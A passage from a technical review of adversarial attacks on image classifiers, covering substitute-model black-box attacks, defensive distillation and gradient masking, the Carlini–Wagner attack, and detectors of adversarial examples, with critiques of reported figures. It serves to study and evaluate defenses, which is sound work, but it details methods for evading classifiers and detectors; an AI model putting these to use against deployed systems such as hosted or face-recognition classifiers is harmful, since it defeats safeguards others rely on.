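5. Return to step 2, and repeat for several rounds.

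The new images lie where the substitute's output changes fastest, so their labels give more information about the target's class boundaries than the labels of random images would. When Papernot and colleagues tried random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. The set doubles with each round, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds. After 800 queries, 96.19% of the team's altered images fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, and 88.94% fooled one hosted by Google.

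They then used the method on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they computed it on the distilled network itself, but succeeded at every temperature when they computed it on the substitute and submitted the results to the distilled network. The substitute learns only from labels, which don't depend on how large the target's logits are. It trains at an ordinary temperature, so its softmax does not saturate and its gradients are usable.

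Papernot and colleagues called the general problem gradient masking. A defense masks gradients when it leaves an attacker no useful slopes to follow but does not remove the nearby adversarial examples. Their example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image. It has no useful gradient, yet it often mislabels adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of itself. Keeping the sensitive directions secret doesn't help, because an attacker can discover them on another model. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) states the general rule that adversarial examples transferred from a substitute model can evade a defense that only disrupts the methods for finding them and does not correct the network's mistakes.

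Substitutes can also reveal masking. An attacker with the real network can do anything an outsider can, so if the outsider succeeds more often, the direct attack is not working properly. Papernot and colleagues saw this in a network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15. When they attacked it at ε = 0.3, direct FGSM succeeded 10.12% of the time and examples from a substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. Against a network trained with ε = 0.3, the same attacks succeeded 0.91% and 1.31% of the time, only a slight gap.

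Papernot and colleagues suggested that distillation masks gradients only in small neighborhoods around the training images. Katzir and Elovici argue instead that it removes the gradient wherever the network labels an image correctly, whether or not the image is near a training image. Where the original network is wrong, they argue, distillation only makes it more certain of the wrong label, so images that fool a substitute usually fool the distilled network too. Their account fits the arithmetic of saturation better, although it does not explain why FGSM failed after the division.

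Attackers don't even need a substitute. The attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses only the target network's final labels, and it found adversarial examples for distilled networks without significantly larger changes than ordinary networks required. By 2017, Papernot and McDaniel themselves had written that attackers could evade defensive distillation. They attributed this to gradient masking and "numerical instabilities", and proposed a revised defense.

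### Finding out why an attack fails

Carlini and Wagner advised designers to find out why an attack fails against their defense. It may fail because adversarial examples have become rare, or for a superficial reason that a small change to the attack can overcome. Since no one can test a defense against every future attack, they also asked designers to look for an argument that existing attacks cannot be adapted.

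The original distillation paper already contained a clue to why attacks failed. It reported slopes below 10⁻⁴⁰ for most CIFAR-10 images, close to the smallest positive number that a 32-bit format can hold. A network can have such tiny slopes because its output changes slowly over a wide area or because its softmax has saturated. Researchers can distinguish these causes by repeating the attack with smaller logits, but not from the size of the slopes alone.

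*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automated some of these checks. One looks for gradients that are exactly zero or cannot be computed. Another runs the attack again with no limit on distortion. The attacker can then turn any image into any other, so an attack that still fails must be defective. Both checks flagged the original style of evaluation on a distilled MNIST network, in which the network kept 95% accuracy under attack. When the attack used the logits instead of the softmax, accuracy fell to 1%.

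Those tests allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn every digit into the same uniform gray square. No classifier can label ten identical gray squares as ten different digits, so an accuracy of 95% shows that the attack was broken. Because the limit was so large, the 1% does not measure how close the adversarial examples are to the original images. Pintor and colleagues also ran a newer attack that adjusts its own step size. With the usual loss, computed from probabilities, the gradient was still missing and the network's accuracy stayed at 99%. With a loss computed from the logits, the same attack brought accuracy down to 0%.

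Dividing the logits by the training temperature restores the gradient, but an attacker who doesn't know the temperature can rescale them another way. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, divide each image's logits by the gap between the two highest, then multiply them by a factor chosen to keep rounding errors small. Gaps of 500 and 5 therefore end up the same size.

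The same pattern appears in a newer paper, *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025), in which Xuan, Yang and Li trained networks at high temperatures without distillation and ran them at temperature 1. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM steps while keeping the total change within a limit. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 0% for a network trained at temperature 1, 0.56% at temperature 10, 91% at temperature 30 and 94% at temperature 100. But an attack that used Carlini and Wagner's loss, with the same limit, reduced accuracy at temperature 100 to 37%.

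Xuan and colleagues present the results as a real gain in robustness. They reason that attacking at temperature 1 leaves the gradients at full strength, but the softmax of a network trained at a high temperature saturates at temperature 1. The sudden jump between temperatures 10 and 30 also looks like an effect of rounding small gradients to zero. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it should keep working as the gradients shrink and fail abruptly once they reach zero. Part of the gain may be real, because the network trained at temperature 100 held up somewhat better against Carlini and Wagner's loss than the one trained at temperature 1, which scored 19%. Running PGD again with the logits divided by the training temperature would show how much of the gain is real.

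## The Carlini–Wagner attack and its results on distilled networks

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner published a modified version of JSMA for use against defensive distillation. In August they published a new attack, now known by their names, that works on both distilled and ordinary networks. It assumes the attacker has perfect knowledge of the network. In slides from a later talk, they explain that gradient descent "works very well for training neural networks", so it should also work for breaking them. To use it, they needed to express the attacker's goal in a form that gradient descent can handle.

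### Distortion plus a weighted loss

The attack starts from the same problem as L-BFGS. Given an image x and a target label t, find the image x′ that solves

minimize distortion(x, x′)
such that C(x′) = t and every pixel of x′ lies between 0 and 1

The condition C(x′) = t causes the difficulty. An image either has the target label or doesn't, so the condition gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a loss f that is zero or less when the network gives the target label and positive otherwise. They add this loss to the distortion:

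minimize distortion(x, x′) + c · f(x′)

L-BFGS puts the weight c on the distortion. Here c is on the loss, so a larger c gives more importance to reaching the target label. The loss that worked best in their tests is the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit:

f(x′) = max( (highest Z(x′)ᵢ among the other classes) − Z(x′)ₜ, 0 )

If the target's logit is 3 and the highest other logit is 8, the loss is 5. The loss is zero whenever the target's logit equals or exceeds the highest other logit. After that, the search can lower its objective only by reducing the distortion.

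An example with a single dimension shows what c does. Suppose an image can change only by moving a distance d in one direction, and that the original class leads the target by 2 − 2d. The label changes at d = 1. The attack minimizes

d² + c · max(2 − 2d, 0)

Before the boundary, the slope of this sum is 2d − 2c, which is zero at d = c. With c = 0.5, the search stops at d = 0.5, halfway to the boundary, and the attack fails. With c = 1, the search reaches the boundary. Any larger c gives the same result, because past the boundary the loss is zero and d² only grows.

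Now multiply the logits by 100, which is roughly what distillation at T = 100 does. The sum becomes

d² + c · max(200 − 200d, 0)

and its lowest point before the boundary is at d = 100c. The boundary is still at d = 1, but c = 0.01 is now enough to reach it. An attacker who searches for a suitable c therefore adjusts to the larger logits automatically, without knowing the temperature. The softmax may be saturated, but this loss never uses it.

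On a real network, c can also be too large. The first steps then go wherever the loss falls fastest, almost regardless of distortion, and the search ends at an image further from the original than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. They chose the smallest c that works and found it by binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. In 70% of cases, the resulting distortion was within 5% of that given by the best c for the image, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

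### Keeping the pixels valid

Gradient descent can push a pixel below 0 or above 1, outside the valid brightness range. Clipping every pixel back into range after each step fixes this but interferes with optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Another remedy is to clip inside the loss function, but the gradient for a pixel far above 1 is then zero, so it doesn't indicate that lowering the pixel would help.

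Carlini and Wagner instead change the variable. They write each pixel as

x′ᵢ = ½ · (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and search over w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1 whatever value w takes. For instance, w = 0 gives a pixel of 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. The search over w has no limits to respect, so any optimizer can run it. They used one called Adam, which found images of the same quality as plain gradient descent did, but in far fewer steps. To avoid getting stuck at a poor solution, the attack also starts from several random points near the original image.

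The last step is to round each pixel's brightness to a whole number from 0 to 255, because image files store it that way. The attack's changes can be so small that rounding undoes them. If so, the attack adjusts one pixel at a time until the label changes again. This never failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests, and all their success rates are for rounded images.

### Seven losses compared

The logit gap was one of seven losses that Carlini and Wagner tested on 1,000 cases, with 20 rounds of binary search for c and 10,000 steps of Adam in each round. They used three ways of choosing the target. The average case picks a wrong label at random, while the best and worst cases try every wrong label and keep the easiest or hardest. These are the MNIST results with the tanh method:

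| Loss | Success, random target | Mean distortion | Success, hardest target | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| Gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| Gap between probabilities, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| Target's shortfall below a probability of 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
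| Gap between logits | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| Gap between logits, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The distortions are misleading without the success rates. The loss based on the gap between probabilities has the lowest distortion in the table, 2.93 for the hardest targets. But that average covers only the 18% of cases in which the attack worked, which were probably the easy ones. Among the four losses that always succeeded, the logit gap needed the smallest changes. The seven losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

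In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven loss functions, cross-entropy reached every target, with about 25% more distortion than the logit gap. The three losses built on plain probabilities failed about half the time or more on random targets. These results don't support Carlini and Wagner's claim that cross-entropy performed worst.

The method of keeping pixels valid mattered less. With the logit gap and random targets, the mean distortion was 3.47 with tanh, slightly worse than the 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss. These distortions are about twice the 1.76 that the finished L2 attack needed on the same dataset. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but these figures may be squared distances, since 1.76 squared is about 3.1.

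### Why plain probabilities make a poor loss

A single value of c has to balance distortion against loss throughout the search, so the loss should have a similar slope from start to finish, as the logit gap does. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from natural images to their adversarial counterparts and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat around the natural image and steep near the boundary. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ (one millionth) near the natural image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example.

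No single value of c works at both ends of that curve. c must be about a million for the search to move at all, but near the boundary a value that large makes the distortion irrelevant. When Carlini and Wagner had the attack select c for the loss based on a probability of 0.5, the average value was 10⁶.

The one-dimensional example shows the same effect if the original class starts with a lead of 20, so that the gap is 20 − 20d. With the logit gap as the loss, c = 0.1 is enough to reach the boundary, and the slope of the loss is constant along the way. If the loss is instead the target's shortfall below a probability of 0.5, the target's probability rises at a slope of only 0.00000004 at d = 0, and the search stalls within the first twentieth of the distance unless c is at least about 900,000. With c that large, the loss term at the boundary is about two million times as steep as the distortion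 term. In one dimension this might only cause an overshoot, but with hundreds of pixels the search can also move in a poor direction.

This explains why the three losses built on plain probabilities failed. Carlini and Wagner apply the same argument to cross-entropy, but it is less convincing there because cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the target's probability, which cancels the flat part of the curve. The formula that Katzir and Elovici used to explain targeted FGSM gives cross-entropy a strong gradient towards a wrong label near a natural image. The fifth loss in the table also takes a logarithm, and it did almost as well as the logit gap. Of the formulas printed for these two losses, one has the wrong sign and the other takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. After correcting these mistakes in the obvious way, the two losses differ only by a constant and should perform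 identically, so it is unclear why cross-entropy needed larger changes.

Losses based on probabilities can work well in attacks that have no constant c. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used versions of PGD to attack 29 networks trained on adversarial examples. A loss based on the gap between probabilities lowered accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points more than the best of the other losses, which included the logit gap. This doesn't contradict the 2016 results, because PGD limits the distortion directly instead of balancing it against the loss. PGD also uses only the signs of the gradients, so small gradients don't slow it down.

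### Adding a margin

The complete loss has one more setting, the confidence parameter κ:

f(x′) = max( (highest Z(x′)ᵢ among the other classes) − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

With κ = 0, the attack stops at the boundary, where the target class is barely ahead. With a higher κ, the search continues until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ. A lead of 20 means that the network assigns the target about 500 million times the probability of the next class. A higher κ also requires more distortion. In the first one-dimensional example, κ = 2 moves the solution from d = 1 to d = 2.

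Since κ is measured in logits, the same value has different effects on different networks. If the logits are 100 times larger, κ = 2 moves the solution only to d = 1.01. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they measured distortion and raised it only to make adversarial examples transfer.

### The L0 and L-infinity versions

The L0 attack works by elimination because the number of altered pixels doesn't change smoothly, so it can't be minimized directly with the L2 attack's method. The L0 attack first runs the L2 attack on the whole image, then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the pixel's change by the slope of the loss at that pixel. It restores the pixel that contributed least to its original value and keeps it fixed. It then repeats the procedure with the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution to save time, until the L2 attack can no longer reach the target.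 The method can't shrink the resulting set of pixels any further, though a smaller set may exist elsewhere in the image. JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no altered pixels and adding more.

L-infinity causes a different problem because it depends only on the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. Gradient descent reduces the first but may increase the second, then does the reverse, and can go back and forth without progress. The L-infinity version of the attack instead penalizes every change above a threshold τ by the amount of the excess, so it reduces all the large changes together. The threshold starts at 1. Each time the attack finds an adversarial example with every change below τ, it lowers τ by 10%. It stops when it can't find one.

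### Results on ordinary networks

Carlini and Wagner first compared their three attacks with earlier ones on undefended networks. With the easiest target for each image, the mean L2 distortion was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. With random targets on MNIST, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average and the better version of JSMA changed 45. They also attacked a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In one extreme case, they could give an image a wrong label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change nobody could see.

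The new attack's advantage was smaller in L-infinity, where the best earlier method was FGSM repeated in many small steps. With random targets on MNIST, the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.16 for the new attack and 0.19 for repeated FGSM. On CIFAR-10 with the easiest targets, repeated FGSM needed a smaller change, 0.0078 against 0.0092, contrary to the paper's claim that its attacks found closer adversarial examples on every dataset and distance measure.

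The new L2 and L-infinity attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier methods, though never more than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for an attacker, but the attacks are too slow for producing training data.

### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner then distilled networks at T = 100 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the same design as in the original distillation experiments. The earlier attacks all failed. The new ones reached the target every time, in all three measures and even with the hardest targets. The mean distortions for random targets were:

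| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that "distillation has added almost no value". This is fair for MNIST, where distortion rose by between 13% and 25%. On CIFAR-10, the L2 distortion rose by 82% and the L-infinity distortion by 77%, and for the hardest targets the largest change to a pixel doubled, from 0.019 to 0.038. They don't discuss these increases, which are not negligible. They describe the L-infinity attack as doing about equally well on distilled and undistilled networks, which is true only for MNIST.

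The defense still didn't do what its designers had hoped. An L2 distortion of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.011, or less than 3 of the 255 brightness steps. DeepFool needed a larger distortion, 0.85, on the undefended network, so the choice of attack affected the measured distance more than the defense did. The true increase may be smaller than 82%, because the attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Some of the difference could also come from chance variation between two training runs.

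To test whether higher temperatures pushed adversarial examples further away, Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA, a weak attack, failed more often as the temperature rose, as in the original experiments. But the mean distortion of the L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05), so raising the temperature had not moved the adversarial examples further away. Carlini and Wagner didn't repeat this experiment on CIFAR-10, where it might have explained the increase.

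### Transfer with high confidence

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's logits or gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, with κ set high enough that the network mislabeled them with high confidence, and gave them to the distilled network. The idea is that an image far past one network's decision boundary has probably crossed the other network's too, while an image just past it may not have.

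Carlini and Wagner first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. As κ increased from 0 to 20, the share of adversarial examples that transferred rose steadily to almost 100%. When the second network was distilled at T = 100, the share reached about 100% only at κ = 40.

Both values of κ refer to logits of an ordinary network, so they are comparable, and the distilled network did require a larger margin. This agrees with the slightly larger distortions that the direct attack needed on MNIST. But an attacker can choose any margin that keeps the image recognizable, so requiring a larger one makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

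Carlini and Wagner advised designers to test a defense both by attacking it directly with the L2 version of their attack and by trying to transfer high-confidence adversarial examples to it from an unprotected network. The second test also works on defenses that mask gradients.

### Use as a benchmark

The paper proposed the attacks as a baseline for testing future defenses, and researchers still use them that way. *QShield* (2026) calls the L2 version a highly recommended primary method for evaluating defenses, and *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) applies it to a network that analyzes CT scans. *AdvScan* (2026), a study of detection, uses it alongside FGSM and PGD and notes that it takes much more computation. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) follows the original procedure by setting κ = 0, finding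 c by binary search and reporting the mean L2 distortion.

Other researchers use the name "CW" for a different attack. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) reports accuracy under "CW" with each pixel allowed to change by at most 4/255, a limit the original attack does not have. Results of this kind usually come from an attack like PGD run with Carlini and Wagner's logit-gap loss, so they are not comparable with the distortions in the 2016 paper.

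The Carlini–Wagner attack is no longer the strongest available for a given amount of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations, allowing each 2,000 passes through the network per image, enough for about 1,000 steps. It scored each by how close its changes came to the smallest that any of the attacks had found. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, three versions of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack scored about 96%, and the best attack scored 98.9%. When scores were averaged over five networks, none of the three was among the top five L2 attacks, and the L-infinity version scored 62.5%, which put it among the five worst L-infinity attacks.

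The limit on computation puts the Carlini–Wagner attack at a disadvantage because the attack spends much of its time searching for c. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 200,000 steps per image. The attack's score also depends on the implementation. On the same undefended network, a version from another software library scored only 65%, and on a network trained to resist attacks, different versions scored from 45% to 95%. A defense that withstands the attack in a test may therefore have withstood only a weak implementation.

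According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, users can save time by fixing c in advance. This common shortcut is less reliable on distilled networks because the right value of c depends on the size of the logits. A value that suits an ordinary network would be about 100 times too large for one distilled at T = 100, and the attack would then overstate the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

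### The revised defense of May 2017

Papernot and McDaniel's revised defense still trains two networks in turn, but it keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, so training no longer pushes the logits to grow and saturate the softmax. The second network now learns how uncertain the first was about each training image.

They measure uncertainty with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in a network and is normally used only during training. The trained first network labels each image 20 times with dropout on, and they take the variance of its logits as the uncertainty. If the logits hardly change from one pass to the next, uncertainty is low.

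The second network has an extra output, the outlier class, for inputs that don't resemble the training data. Each training image gets a new label that divides the probability between two classes:

- outlier class: α · (the image's variance / the highest variance of any training image)
- correct class: the remainder

With α = 0.9, an image with half the highest variance gets 0.45 for the outlier class and 0.55 for its correct class. The most uncertain image gets 0.9 for the outlier class. To deal with very small changes to an image, Papernot and McDaniel also added a term to the training loss based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong one. The network responds correctly to an attack if it gives the image its true label or puts it in the outlier class.

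They tested the defense on MNIST with FGSM, JSMA and an optimization attack modeled on Carlini and Wagner's, which fooled an undefended network 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time. The revised defense handled a large share of the FGSM and JSMA images correctly as long as the L2 distortion stayed below 4. At distortions above 5, the changes began to alter the digits themselves. The defense lowered accuracy from 98.41% to 97.28% and put fewer than 1% of natural images in the outlier class.

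Papernot and McDaniel also checked for gradient masking. They made adversarial examples using substitute networks, some defended and some not, and tested them on the defended network. The success rates were similar to those of direct attacks, so there was no sign of masking. This check provided better evidence than the original tests of distillation.

With its confidence parameter κ between 2 and 2.5, the optimization attack still often produced images that the network assigned to neither the correct class nor the outlier class. The attacker chooses κ, so one weak range is enough. An attacker with perfect knowledge could find that range by trying a few values on his own copy of the network.

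Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary, and they ran the two slower attacks on fewer images than they used for FGSM. They chose MNIST because adversarial examples transfer easily there, which makes it a hard test of a defense against attackers without access to the model. But in the same month, Carlini and Wagner warned against testing defenses on MNIST alone, because MNIST's security properties seemed to differ from those of CIFAR-10. Nobody appears to have tested the revised defense independently, so its resistance to an attack designed against it is unknown.

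Tests of newer defenses give some reason to doubt the extra class. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examined CIFAR-10 networks with "dummy" classes, extra outputs meant to absorb adversarial images harmlessly. An ordinary attack lowers the score of the true class and may push the image into a dummy class. One network's accuracy was 50.2% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but 40.7% under an attack whose loss also lowered the dummy class's score. Another network's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 34.0%.

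Those networks had also been trained on adversarial examples, so the figures don't apply to the 2017 defense. The optimization attack that Papernot and McDaniel used may already have accounted for the outlier class. It targeted a real digit, and a logit-gap loss that covers every class reaches zero only when the target has a higher logit than the outlier class too. When FGSM only raises the loss for the correct label, it doesn't have to avoid the outlier class, so that class could catch many of its images without making the digits any harder to confuse with one another.

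## Detectors trained on adversarial examples

After the Carlini–Wagner attack broke defensive distillation, several groups tried to detect adversarial examples instead of labeling them correctly. Three of these groups generated adversarial examples and trained a network to distinguish them from natural images.

A detector can be useful even if it can't recover the right label. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) suggests that when a detector flags an input as manipulated, a partly autonomous system could hand control to a person, or a face recognition system could have someone check the identity.

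There was also a theoretical reason to expect detection to work. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued that adversarial examples must differ statistically from the training data, because a classifier would label them correctly if they came from the same distribution. They concluded that an arms race between attackers and defenders was not inevitable. The argument shows that a large batch of images that a good classifier always mislabels can't be an ordinary sample of natural images. But it doesn't identify how the images differ, and the difference may vary between attacks, so a detector trained on one attack's images could learn to recognize something that another attack's images lack.

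### Ten detectors and three tests

In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner published their study of ten detectors from seven recent papers. The detectors fall into four groups:

- Three train a network to recognize adversarial examples.
- Three use principal component analysis, which describes images by the directions in which a dataset varies most.
- Two compare the statistical distributions of natural and adversarial images.
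- Two rely on randomness in the network or on blurring the image.

Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against up to three kinds of attacker, using their L2 attack throughout. For the perfect-knowledge test, they wrote a new loss function for each detector. They needed the limited-knowledge test only when the zero-knowledge attack had failed and the perfect-knowledge attack had succeeded, because otherwise its outcome was already clear.

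The zero-knowledge test favored the three trained detectors, because Carlini and Wagner trained them on images from the Carlini–Wagner attack and then tested them on new images from the same attack.

They also used a strict standard for calling a detector broken. They assumed the defender would accept a false positive rate of 50%, and aimed to reduce the true positive rate to 50%, which is no better than chance. A real defender would probably need a false positive rate well below 1%, and a real attacker might be satisfied with evading detection much less than half the time.

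Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the designers had not released their code. Their version of Grosse and colleagues' detector caught nearly 100% of FGSM and JSMA images, and their version of Metzen and colleagues' caught 99%. These rates matter because a badly rebuilt detector would be easy to break. They tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not ImageNet, where adversarial examples need even less distortion than on CIFAR-10.

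### An extra class for adversarial images

Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier one more output, an outlier class reserved for adversarial examples. An MNIST network then has eleven classes. The training takes three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Attack it on every training image and label the results as outliers.
3. Train a new classifier on both sets of images, with two natural images for every adversarial one.

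The network rejects any image it assigns to the eleventh class. The outlier class in Papernot and McDaniel's revised distillation works similarly, but that network learns it from natural images whose classification is uncertain instead of from adversarial ones.

On MNIST, the extra class lowered accuracy from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network rejected about 0.5% of natural digits. Grosse and colleagues then attacked the new network directly, using the same kind of attack as in training. It flagged 99.8% of FGSM images at ε = 0.2 and all of those with ε above 0.5. It flagged 83.8% of JSMA images, which were limited to 80 changed pixels, and misclassified most of the rest.

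They also considered two adaptive attackers. One switches to an attack that the detector hasn't seen. A network trained on JSMA images flagged 96.6% of FGSM images at ε = 0.275, but a network trained on FGSM images flagged only 9.6% of JSMA images and was fooled by the rest. The other attacker crafts images on a substitute network. When the substitute had the same training data as the target, its JSMA images fooled the defended network 2.7% of the time if the substitute had no outlier class and about 6.7% if it had one. Both rates were lower than the 16.2% for the direct attack, so there was no sign of the gradient masking that had made distillation look secure.

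The results were weaker for data other than images. On a collection of Android apps, training with the extra class did not stop JSMA from disguising malicious apps as harmless ones, but it raised the number of features the attack had to change from 2.3 to 5.8. Grosse and colleagues count this as a 150% increase in the attacker's effort, but six is still a small share of an app's 955 features.

JSMA was the strongest attack in their image tests, though they cite the Carlini–Wagner attack. In a revised version, they acknowledge that optimization attacks can defeat the defense and note that these attacks need more computation.

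### A separate network

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to label images as natural or adversarial. The detector takes only the image as input, so a defender can place it in front of any classifier without retraining the classifier.

Gong and colleagues tested their detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They generated the adversarial images with FGSM and its targeted version. On CIFAR-10, these images cut the classifier's accuracy from 82.8% to 15.0%, and the detector correctly classified about 99% of the natural images and practically all of the adversarial ones. It did at least as well on the other two datasets.

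Gong and colleagues also tried to disguise the adversarial images by attacking the detector in a second round. The detector still flagged all of them, and they concluded that it was robust. But when they applied the same second round to natural images, the detector flagged nearly all of those too. They didn't consider this a problem, since the detector's job is to block adversarial images. However, it suggests that the detector may have learned to spot the uniform pattern that an FGSM step leaves on an image. If so, a second step of the same kind would add more of the pattern instead of hiding it. An attack that searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector wouldn't have to leave such a pattern.

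Two of their other experiments support this reading. They trained a CIFAR-10 detector on FGSM images with ε = 0.03, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and varied ε in the test:

| ε in the test | Adversarial images flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% |

Gong and colleagues reported that the detector missed almost every adversarial image when the change to an image was a third of the size used in training. A detector trained on FGSM images did not work on JSMA images, or vice versa, but one trained on both recognized both more than 99% of the time. The researchers compared the two attacks' images to two unrelated datasets, each of which a network has to learn separately.

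### Reading the classifier's inner layers

Metzen and colleagues also trained a separate detector, but gave it the output of one of the classifier's inner layers instead of the image. The early layers of an image classifier respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to more abstract patterns. For most attacks, the detector worked best on a middle layer, which captures some abstract features but still records where they occur in the image. They kept the classifier's weights fixed while training the detector, so the classifier's accuracy on natural images didn't change.

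Metzen and colleagues used a 32-layer network for CIFAR-10 and tested more attacks than the other two groups: FGSM, two iterative versions of it, and two versions of DeepFool. The FGSM-style attacks could change each color value by at most 1 to 4 of the 255 brightness steps, or an equivalent amount in L2. They measured the detector's accuracy on equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, so guessing scores 50%. The detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that brought the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for those that brought it below 10%. On ten classes from ImageNet, the detector's accuracy was at least 85% for every attack except a weak version of the iterative L2 attack, against which it did no better than chance.

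That failure may have come from the training rather than the images. When Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on a stronger version of the same attack, it was 78% accurate on the weak version. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, detectors trained on large changes did poorly on small ones, while those trained on small changes did fairly well on large ones. This matched Gong and colleagues' results.

Metzen and colleagues suggest that such faint changes are detectable because an image usually has many possible adversarial changes, and these attacks select among them in a regular way that a network can learn. They proposed adding randomness to future attacks to make the selection less regular and therefore harder to detect.

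### Metzen's own adaptive attack

Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the detector's parameters, which they call a dynamic adversary. It repeats small steps of the form

x ← x + α · [(1 − σ) · sign(g₁) + σ · sign(g₂)]

Here g₁ is the direction that most raises the classifier's loss for the correct label, and g₂ is the direction that most lowers the detector's probability that the image is adversarial. The number σ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the attack gives to evading the detector. The attack used α = 0.25 and changed no color value by more than one brightness step in total.

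With σ = 0.3, a value moves by 0.25 when the two directions agree. When they disagree, it moves by 0.25 · (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.1 in the direction that fools the classifier. Below σ = 0.5, the classifier's gradient therefore determines the direction of every move, and the detector's gradient only makes some moves smaller. Even so, at σ = 0.3 and 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier's stayed below 30%.

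They then trained a new detector against this attacker. They generated fresh adversarial images throughout training, using the current detector's gradient and a random σ each time. The new detector was more than 70% accurate whatever σ the attacker chose.

This was a more serious test than any in the other two papers, but 70% is a modest result. If the errors fell equally on both kinds of image, the detector would miss up to 30% of adversarial images and reject up to 30% of natural ones. The test also used the same attack as the training, with the same limit of one brightness step, so the result gives little reason to think the detector would detect images made by a different search or with a slightly larger change.

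### When the attacker is unaware of the detector

The two MNIST detectors did well in Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge test. Grosse and colleagues' network flagged 98.5% of the Carlini–Wagner images and gave about half of the rest their correct label, so fewer than 1% fooled it. Gong and colleagues' detector detected them with 98% accuracy. Detectors trained on untargeted examples from this attack also recognized targeted ones, and those trained on examples that barely crossed the decision boundary recognized ones made with a high confidence parameter κ.

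Neither detector worked nearly as well on CIFAR-10, where both rejected far too many natural images. Gong and colleagues reported about 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although only against FGSM and its targeted version, so Carlini and Wagner are wrong to write that neither paper claimed robustness there.

Metzen and colleagues' detector was hard to train on Carlini–Wagner images. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could produce caught 81% of them and flagged 28% of natural images. Larger detectors, other layers and several detectors at once didn't help much. Carlini and Wagner contrast this with the 99% detection of FGSM and JSMA images to show how much tests on weak attacks can exaggerate a defense's strength. Metzen and colleagues' own measure averages the 81% of adversarial images caught and the 72% of natural images correctly passed. The resulting score of 76.5% isn't far below the roughly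 80% that they reported for the hardest attacks. Their results for DeepFool, which also looks for small changes, had already been worse than those for FGSM.

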